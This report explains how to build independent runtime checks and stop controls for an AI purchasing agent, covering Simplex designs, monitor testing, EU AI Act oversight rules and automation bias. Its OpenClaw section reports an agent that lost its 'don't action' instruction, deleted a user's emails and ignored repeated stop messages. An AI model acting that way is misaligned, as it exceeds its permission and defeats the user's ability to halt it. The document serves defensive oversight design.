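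The two controllers don't have to produce the same output, as long as both meet the safety requirement. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which are less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but still keep the passengers alive. Seals ordered under the reorder rule may likewise cost more than those the agent would order, provided they arrive. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

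Simplex also suits rented models. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test framework for the advice that language models give in industry, cites a later version called Black-Box Simplex, which works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. ADMITBench adopts the separation between the model and an independent evaluator but doesn't claim the formal guarantees of Simplex. A factory shouldn't claim them either, because engineers have no model of suppliers comparable to the few equations that describe a pendulum.

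Two ideas from the 1995 design apply well to agents. One is that the complex component may communicate with the outside world only through the safety unit, which otherwise couldn't confine it. The other is the safety margin, which for systems that move in steps is the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and the accident. If the agent sends orders directly, an unneeded order passes through one hazardous state, in which the company can still cancel it. Holding the order for confirmation adds another.

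### The rules of the check

The factory needs a supervisor with a few fixed rules for event A, the unneeded order above 250,000 euros. The limits here are invented, like the factory's other figures.

| Rule | Limit | Source of the data | If an order exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | 250,000 euros for all lines and later deliveries together | the order itself | hold it until a buyer confirms the need |
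| Daily total | 1.2 million euros overall, 250,000 per supplier | the check's own record of released orders | hold it |
| Stock need | 60 working days of use, in stock and on order | warehouse counts, suppliers' confirmations, recorded use | hold it |
| Approved supplier | a list that only the buyers can change | the buyers' list | reject it |

The overall daily limit is one and a half times normal spending, which leaves room for busy days. The limit per supplier guards against the batch of duplicate orders on the hazard list.

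Only one component may keep the running total. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents sharing a $100,000 budget. Each stays within its rules, but together they exceed the budget if both spend at the same moment. A single component that decides on both proposals prevents this. Two copies of the factory's check could make the same mistake if each read a total of 1.1 million euros and released another 80,000.

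The check also has to be the only route to the suppliers. The company should therefore give the passwords for the suppliers' systems to the check, not the agent, and send the agent's emails through the check too. It could also agree with its suppliers that only orders with a number from the check are binding, which would make a careless sentence in an email much less likely to create a contract.

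If the check breaks down, no orders go out. This is fail-safe with respect to event A, but it will cause event B, the production line stopping for lack of a part, if it lasts too long. The specification needs to set a time limit for repairing the check and name a buyer who can order essential parts in the meantime.

### Three orders

Suppose the agent submits three orders on the same day. All three suppliers are on the approved list, and together the orders stay within the overall daily limit.

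| | Seals | Castings | Control units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and price | 200 at 3 euros | 300 at 1,000 euros | 60 at 4,000 euros |
| Order value | 600 euros | 300,000 euros | 240,000 euros |
| Already in stock | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Daily use | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Supply after the order | 10 working days | 70 working days | 40 working days |
| Decision | release | hold | release |
| Does the factory need it? | yes | no | no |

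The order for castings exceeds the limits for order value, stock need and the supplier's daily total. The agent has mistaken a customer's enquiry for a firm order. A buyer looks for the customer's signed contract, finds none and rejects the purchase. If the factory did need the castings, the buyer would have four days to decide before the hold caused any harm, because the 50 in stock last ten working days and delivery takes six days.

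The order for control units breaks no rule, but the factory's engineers decided yesterday to switch to a different unit next Monday. They told their colleagues by email, but the change isn't in any of the databases. The 20 units in stock are more than enough until then, so the company has bought 240,000 euros' worth of parts that it can't use. The order is slightly too small to count as event A. Five more units would have raised it to 260,000 euros, which would have counted, and a buyer who had read the email might then have stopped it.

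The same kind of gap appeared in an experiment with a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule for how steadily and confidently the detector had to recognise pedestrians, and generated a monitor from it. In 100 difficult drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without any sign of a fault. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that.

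Yang and Wang propose adding a rule after each such discovery. The factory could likewise require engineers to enter a replaced part in a database before the change takes effect. This rule would stop the next order for obsolete control units, but it wouldn't help with a customer who is about to go bankrupt.

### Limits that are too tight

ISO/IEC warn that an AI component under simple, strict limits ends up behaving like the limiter, so it no longer offers any benefit. A company that tightens the limits because of such gaps may run into this problem.

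For example, the reorder rule would buy 200 seals. If the check accepts only quantities between 190 and 210, the agent can change the result by at most ten seals, and the factory might as well use the rule alone. Suppose the supplier offers 10 percent off orders of 1,000 or more. By ordering 1,000, the agent could save 300 euros and leave the factory with seals for 30 working days, well within the 60-day limit, but the tighter check would refuse the order.

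The same limit of 60 working days' stock allows 7,200 euros' worth of seals but 300,000 euros' worth of castings. The company could keep the 60 days for cheap parts and allow only 20 for castings. This would limit the stock of castings to 100,000 euros and restrict the agent mainly where a mistake is expensive.

Lowering the threshold for the hold has a similar effect. If buyers had to confirm every order, the company would have to pay for a purchasing department as well as the agent.

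### When the agent and the check fail together

The check reduces the risk only for mistakes that it doesn't share with the agent. Catalogue data can cause the same problem as the earlier sales forecast with an extra zero. Suppose the supplier starts to sell seals in boxes of 100 while the factory's catalogue still lists them singly. The agent orders 200. The check reads the same catalogue, calculates a value of 600 euros and a supply of ten working days, and releases the order. The supplier delivers 20,000 seals for 60,000 euros, enough for 1,000 working days.

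The check's calculation started from the wrong unit, so no change to its limits would have helped. A comparison with the supplier's confirmation would have shown 60,000 euros instead of 600 while cancellation was still free.

ISO/IEC recommend combining redundancy with diversity, for example different development teams, training data, hardware and sensors. The factory would probably benefit most from a separate source of data. A weekly physical count of the seals can reveal an error that two programs reading the same database would both repeat.

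Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same cases. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

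Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are simply harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, which makes a failure of the next version more likely. Suppose two checks each miss 5 percent of bad orders. If all bad orders were equally hard to recognise, both checks would miss only 0.25 percent:

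0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Now suppose that each check misses 1 percent of the easy cases, which make up nine in ten bad orders, and 41 percent of the hard ones. Each still misses 5 percent overall, but both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

or almost seven times as many. The two programs share no code in this calculation, only the same difficult orders.

This also limits the value of using a second language model as the check, especially one with similar training. The manager in Project Vend, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, shared many of its blind spots. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes collective certification of an agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. A gate enforces the procedure, but the judgement behind it is still probabilistic and depends on good calibration. In the factory, a second model could be a useful extra layer in cases like the control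 units, where the relevant information is in an email.

### A separate check for missing orders

The check for event A runs only when an order arrives, so it can't detect an order that the agent never places. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate an average profit from a file. It found the right answer within a few turns but kept running the same calculation until it reached the turn limit. A purchasing agent stuck in such a loop would let the stock run down without breaking any of the rules for orders.

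*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with safeguards that examine one action at a time. One of its rules required an agent to read a file again after changing it. Such a safeguard could block the change, but it couldn't ensure that the agent read the file afterwards. Before the agent starts, Soteria checks that every successful path through the agent's plan includes the required step. At the end, it checks that no required step is outstanding.

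The factory's check for event B should therefore run on a schedule and start from the list of essential parts. Every morning, it could calculate how many days are left to order each part by subtracting the part's delivery time from its days of stock, counting confirmed deliveries due in time. The check alerts a buyer when two days are left, and the reorder rule places the order when only one is left. This is a small version of Simplex, with the agent as the complex controller and the reorder rule as the trusted one.

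The two checks also need opposite responses to missing data. If the check for event A can't read the stock level, it should hold a large order. If the check for event B can't read it, it should raise an alarm, because a part may be running out. A program with a single default for all faults would protect against only one of the two events.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on a single check. It reasons that whether a plan follows the rules, whether the current situation permits it and whether its execution stays safe depend on information that becomes available at different times. The paper reports no experiment and its main example is a care robot, but the argument fits purchasing reasonably well. The company knows the value of an order before sending it, but learns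 only afterwards that a lorry has broken down.

### How many tests the claim needs

The check for event A may miss at most one bad order in 200, a failure probability of 0.005. To support this claim, the company can submit bad orders to the check and count the misses. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of n tests without a miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent at p = 0.005:

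0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

About 600 bad orders without a miss are therefore enough. If the check misses one, the company could instead aim for about 950 tests with only that one miss. More likely, it will repair the fault, and then it should start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

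Without the check, the agent itself could make the mistake only twice in 10 million orders. The same calculation then gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000002 = 15 million faultless orders

At 50,000 orders a year, this takes 300 years. Waiting for 600 real demands on the check would take just as long, because the agent is expected to attempt only two bad orders a year. The advantage of the check is that the company can test it with invented bad orders. At one a minute, testing its automatic part with 600 of them takes ten hours.

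Butler and Finelli studied much stricter targets, such as a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing to that level with a single system would take more than a million years. They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than the systems run in service, and a purchasing agent is such a system. If a simulated order took ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent could place 15 million orders in about 17 days. At the usual rate of 30 needed large orders a year, the test would include roughly 9,000 of these, which people would have to judge.

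Making the simulation realistic is therefore a bigger obstacle than the computing time. The simulation would have to reproduce 300 years of suppliers' emails, shortages and price changes, with unusual situations occurring about as often as in reality, and nobody knows how often that is. The company would also have to run it again for each new version of the model.

A clean service record is limited evidence that a system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. On that basis, an agent that has gone one year without placing an unneeded large order has a 50 percent chance of another such year, while the company's target is one bad order in 100 years.

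### What the 600 tests assume

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the failure probability is the same for each. Suppose the testers write 30 different bad orders and make 20 versions of each by changing the date and the part number. If the check responds the same way to every version of an order, the 600 tests count as only 30. Thirty tests without a miss support only a failure probability below about 0.095, which is 19 times the target.

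The test orders must also resemble the bad orders the agent will attempt. ISO/IEC call this a key assumption of any statistical evaluation. They suggest including rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice, in proportion to the risk. Testers could start from the hazard list and mix wrong quantities, wrong parts, misread enquiries and duplicates, at different values and on different days. When the agent's model changes, they need to check whether its mistakes have changed too.

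IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. The factory's target is modest enough for statistical testing to work.

The buyer is the hardest part of the check to test. Holding a bad order prevents nothing if the buyer then confirms it by mistake. If the software misses one bad order in 1,000 but the buyer wrongly confirms one in 20, the whole check fails about once in 20 attempts, ten times too often. Tests would have to include the buyer, who normally sees about 30 large orders a year. Adding 600 invented ones would change the job so much that the result might not apply to ordinary days. The company could instead claim less reliability for the buyer and rely on a second layer, such as the hourly comparison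 of orders with needs.

### Experiments with runtime checks

Researchers have mostly tested such checks on simulated tasks, where they can count the mistakes prevented and the work lost. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) tried to predict danger before an agent broke a rule. For each household task, they recorded 30 runs of an agent based on GPT-4o mini and used them to estimate how likely each situation was to end badly. Their monitor intervened when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold.

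| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ask the agent to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. A purchasing agent with a monitor set this strictly would soon cause event B. Asking the agent to reconsider preserved far more of its work but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping the agent did.

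Wang and colleagues measured false alarms separately, in simulated driving. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised none in the safe scenarios. At 0.5 it flagged 75 percent of those scenarios, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them. But higher thresholds also gave earlier warnings. In one collision scenario, the warning time rose from about 13 seconds to 39.

Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal drives, but they calculate that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. In a factory with 200 orders a day, that rate would mean about seven unnecessary holds a day, so 100 tests are too few to show that a check won't disrupt the work.

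The tests of Soteria come closer to purchasing, because the agents handled customers' orders. In Soteria, a language model first writes a plan, and a program checks it against formal rules. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. In the comparison described here, He et al. tested Soteria against simpler safeguards on 114 retail tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6.

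| Safeguard | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| a language model judges each action (NeMo Guardrails) | 43.0% | 38.6% | 16 | $0.35 |
| fixed rules for actions (AgentSpec) | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 | $0.38 |
| behavioural contracts (ABC) | 35.1% | 29.8% | 13 | $0.36 |
| verified plan and monitor (Soteria) | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |

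The three simpler safeguards prevented few violations and reduced the number of completed tasks. Soteria did much better on both counts, partly because an agent with a verified plan can still proceed after a block. In the factory, the check could give the reason for a rejection and the stock figures it used, so that the agent can correct the quantity. It should also limit the number of retries, because each one is another demand on the check.

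Soteria's count of zero violations covers only the rules that the researchers had written down. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while examining the results, which a factory couldn't do before a bad order went out. Soteria's advantage was also smaller on a set of office and file tasks. Without a safeguard, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of these tasks, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all without a violation.

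A factory can measure the work lost to unnecessary holds before it relies on its own check. Sha and colleagues recommend first running a new component alongside the old one and monitoring its output without using it. The factory could run its check this way for a month and record which of the roughly 4,200 orders it would have held. If buyers find no unnecessary holds among them, the true rate of such holds is probably below 0.07 percent, or about one order a week. The factory would learn very little about how often the check misses bad orders, since the agent would most likely not attempt any that month.

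## Stop controls, human takeover and what EU law requires

A check with fixed rules will let some bad orders through, such as the one for control units that the factory had just decided to replace. If a person notices such a mistake first, they need a way to stop the purchasing agent. EU law requires a stop control for some AI systems, and the requirement includes the term "safe state".

### The stop button in Article 14

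The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its technical requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it (point 4(e), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). A stop button or other means of interruption must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

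The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that sorts CVs for a recruiter may need less oversight than one that sends out rejections by itself. Its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's financial losses. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A provider might therefore supply a stop button and leave the emergency plan to the deployer.

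The Act doesn't define "safe state", and it applies the term to the AI system, whereas IEC 61508 applies it to the equipment under control. On a narrow reading, a program that stops without damaging its data meets the requirement.

Suppose a recruitment system ranks 400 applicants and emails rejections as it goes. After 250 applicants, a recruiter notices that the system marks down everyone over 50 and presses stop. The program halts, but the applicants it has rejected remain rejected, and the risk to their fundamental rights continues. Article 14 aims to minimise that risk, so it should probably be read as requiring a safe halt to deal with the effects of those rejections too. For example, the system could hold each rejection for a day before sending it, so that the recruiter can withdraw it.

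Halting a credit scoring system stops approvals as well as refusals, so an applicant who needs a loan by Friday may lose a flat. The bank therefore needs staff who can decide urgent cases. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

### Backup and fail-safe plans in Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Providers can use other methods instead.

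Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it leaves predetermined boundaries, according to the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX. An engineer would call this a trip, and a trip is not fail-safe in the engineering sense if the monitor that triggers it can crash unnoticed. A buyer who receives a "fail-safe plan" from a vendor should therefore ask what happens when the monitor fails.

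### Purchasing agents and shift planners

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because Annex III of the Act lists its intended use. The list includes recruitment, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and allocating tasks by "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). It does not include ordering parts, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive.

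The product route doesn't usually cover a purchasing agent either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Automation and performance optimisation alone don't count. However, a component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its provider intends.

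The table applies the Commission's draft and its published examples to tasks that a factory might give an agent.

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| order bearings from a company | no | purchasing is not on the list |
| judge whether a supplier company is creditworthy | no | the credit category covers natural persons |
| rank freelance technicians for a repair | possibly | ranking self-employed people can affect their access to work |
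| assign shifts by availability and forklift permits | no | these are objective requirements of the job |
| assign shifts by punctuality and managers' ratings | yes | these describe individual behaviour |

A high-risk classification is most likely to surprise the company where the agent deals with freelance technicians. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers and a recruitment agency's tool that shortlists contractors. A factory's agent is neither, but if it chooses between individuals for work, the company should get legal advice before treating the choice as ordinary purchasing.

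A vendor can't avoid the classification by adding an approval step, because the Commission's draft guidelines base it on the intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The Commission also assesses linked agents together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

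A shift-planning agent needs a different safe state from a purchasing agent. Suppose the factory's planning agent uses punctuality and ratings to draw up the shifts for 60 workers every Thursday. One Wednesday, the personnel department discovers that the agent has been giving fewer shifts to people who had been ill. If the manager stops the agent and repeats last week's roster, every shift has enough staff, but the same people lose shifts again. If there is no roster at all, Monday's early shift may have no forklift driver. A simple rotation based on availability and permits would prevent both problems if the manager has one ready.

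Such a planner may also reinforce its own mistakes. A worker with fewer shifts has fewer chances to earn good ratings, so the planner may rank them even lower next month. For systems that keep learning while in use, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, largely because the standards were late.

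| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and shift planning | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| safety components and products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that releases a shift planner in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't list which changes qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

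Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first such standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it had taken effect as a harmonised standard five days earlier. It covers quality management, so it can help a provider organise its work, but not decide in what state a shift planner should halt.

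The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, would be the natural place for that. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still under development, along with the standard on risk management. The draft of the risk management standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. In the meantime, companies can consult the guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

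CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have also shortened their procedure. Under an exceptional measure, a draft that passes the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A company that objects to a vague passage about safe states may therefore see it published unchanged. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

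The missing standard matters more because no outside body examines most of these systems before sale. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can currently require an independent assessment. The vendor of a shift planner, for example, assesses its own product and, for now, decides what counts as a safe halt.

### Learned safety components in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers presses and cranes, the kind of machinery functional safety comes from. It also covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise hands near a press and stops the slide. The manufacturer has to involve an independent assessment body in certifying such a component.

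The regulation also forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. These systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show that data to the authorities for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned before sale and no longer changes. For safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows learning only before operation, so a manufacturer that follows this advice might claim that its component falls outside the category. A cautious manufacturer would involve the assessment body anyway.

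Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the Act, including Articles 14 and 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a learned safety component in a machine must meet only the Machinery Regulation's own requirements.

The regulation's rules for emergency stops are a good model for a purchasing agent, although the regulation doesn't apply to one. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It supplements other protective measures and can't replace them. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine.

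### Stop messages that did not stop OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that her agent had started deleting her emails and that she "couldn't stop it" from her phone. The programmer Simon Willison preserved her account and a description of her screenshots in a blog post (Willison, 2026).

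Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Yue wrote, in an explanation quoted by Willison, that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

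The screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again in capital letters, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

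The main claim is therefore well supported, although the evidence comes from Yue herself. The AI Incident Database describes the events as reported and the agent as having "attempted" to delete emails, while Yue's message refers to actual deletions. At least one command was to move emails to the trash, from which users can often recover them. Her explanation of the cause is plausible, but a screenshot can't confirm it. The agent's admission that it had violated the instruction is even weaker evidence, since a language model can produce an apology without any record of what went wrong.

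The release notes for the software's next version, *openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026), list "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as new messages that trigger a stop. Two of these closely match what Yue had typed, so the earlier version probably treated her messages as ordinary conversation. The new version still requires the phrase to stand alone, and a user in a panic may well write something longer, such as "stop, that's the wrong inbox".

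Yue's instruction to wait and her orders to stop both depended on the agent's software interpreting text correctly. Only a control outside the agent worked, and she had to run to reach it.

### How well people review and take over

The factory relies on a buyer to reject bad orders and to take over when the agent stops. One weakness of such arrangements is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, but experiments in medicine suggest that awareness may not be enough.

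In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
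| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The percentages don't carry over to purchasing, because a buyer's task is easier in one respect. A signed customer contract can show whether the factory needs the castings, while the radiologists had only the image. Still, the experiment suggests hiding the agent's proposal until the buyer has looked up the need and written down a quantity.

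Loss of practice is a separate danger. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

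The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. If lost practice was the cause, the doctors' skills declined within only a few months. A buyer who last placed a full day's orders two years ago may no longer know which supplier answers the phone on a Friday. Working one day a month without the agent would keep the contacts and the list of essential parts current.

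The factory's buyer also gets little practice at rejecting orders. In a typical year, the check holds about 30 large orders that are needed and two that are not. A buyer who confirmed all 32 without reading them would be right 94 percent of the time but would approve both unneeded orders.

The company can test for this by mixing invented bad orders into the real ones and blocking them without the buyer's knowledge. One test a month is too few, because even if the buyer rejects all 12 in a year, the true rate of wrong confirmations could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. One a week gives a useful result in a little over a year, because 59 tests without a mistake support a rate below 5 percent.

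Even with the independent hourly comparison as a second layer, a 5 percent rate would only just meet the target for event A, the unneeded order above 250,000 euros, with no margin for software faults. The company would need either more tests or a better comparison. The company shouldn't count a buyer as a reliable layer just because the process chart shows an approval step.

### The stop control for the factory

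The law doesn't require a stop control for an ordinary purchasing agent, but the factory needs one anyway and could specify it as follows.

| Question | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Any buyer, warehouse supervisor or production supervisor can stop new orders. Only a buyer or the finance director can cancel existing ones. |
| From where? | From a phone, from any office computer, or by calling the person on duty. |
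| What does it revoke? | The agent's permission to send orders, emails and payments, including messages still in the queue. |
| What happens to orders in transit? | Orders for essential parts stand. A buyer reviews the others, starting with the largest. |
| Who buys the next morning? | The reorder rule buys essential parts from 8:00. A named buyer, with a named deputy, handles everything else. |
| How does it end? | The buyer and the finance director both approve the restart. |

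Stopping the agent and cancelling an order need different permissions because a mistaken cancellation can do more harm. If a supervisor stops the agent by mistake, the company has two working days to resume buying before a stoppage becomes unavoidable, even for the scarcest part. If the supervisor also cancels the order for a seal, the company may lose 80,000 euros a day. Supervisors should therefore be allowed to stop the agent on a suspicion, without having to justify it first.

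The stop command has to go to the independent check, which holds the passwords for the suppliers' systems, rather than to the agent. It then works even if the agent misreads messages or its vendor's service is down. Any agents or scheduled tasks that the purchasing agent has started also lose access, because they have no other route to the suppliers. The reorder rule and the daily check for missing orders need their own permissions, or the stop would disable the protection against event B, the stopped production line. The accounts department takes over payments, because suppliers still expect to be paid on time for valid orders.

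Suppose the warehouse supervisor presses stop at 17:30, after seeing a confirmation for castings that nobody needs. The agent places its 200 daily orders evenly between 8:00 and 18:00, so it has already sent 190. A buyer who spends ten minutes on each order would need almost 32 hours to review them all. If 12 of them exceed 20,000 euros, the buyer on duty can review those by 19:30.

The company can cancel any of Tuesday's undispatched orders free of charge until at least 8:00 on Wednesday. But many suppliers will have closed by 19:30 and may not confirm a cancellation before the deadline, so the contracts should treat a cancellation as made when it is sent. The buyer can leave most of the small orders in place. Cancelling them all would incur no fees, but somebody would have to place the necessary ones again by hand.

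On Wednesday at 8:00, the reorder rule takes over the essential parts, and the named buyer starts with those the rule can't handle, such as a part whose supplier has just gone out of business. One buyer can place 48 orders that day, about a quarter of the usual number, so office supplies and spare tools have to wait. If the agent is still off on Thursday afternoon, the finance director has to bring in more buyers or authorise a longer list for the reorder rule.

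Before the restart, the staff save the agent's log and delete the outdated drafts. The company should rehearse the stop every month, from a supervisor's own phone and outside office hours, and measure how long after the stop the last order goes out.
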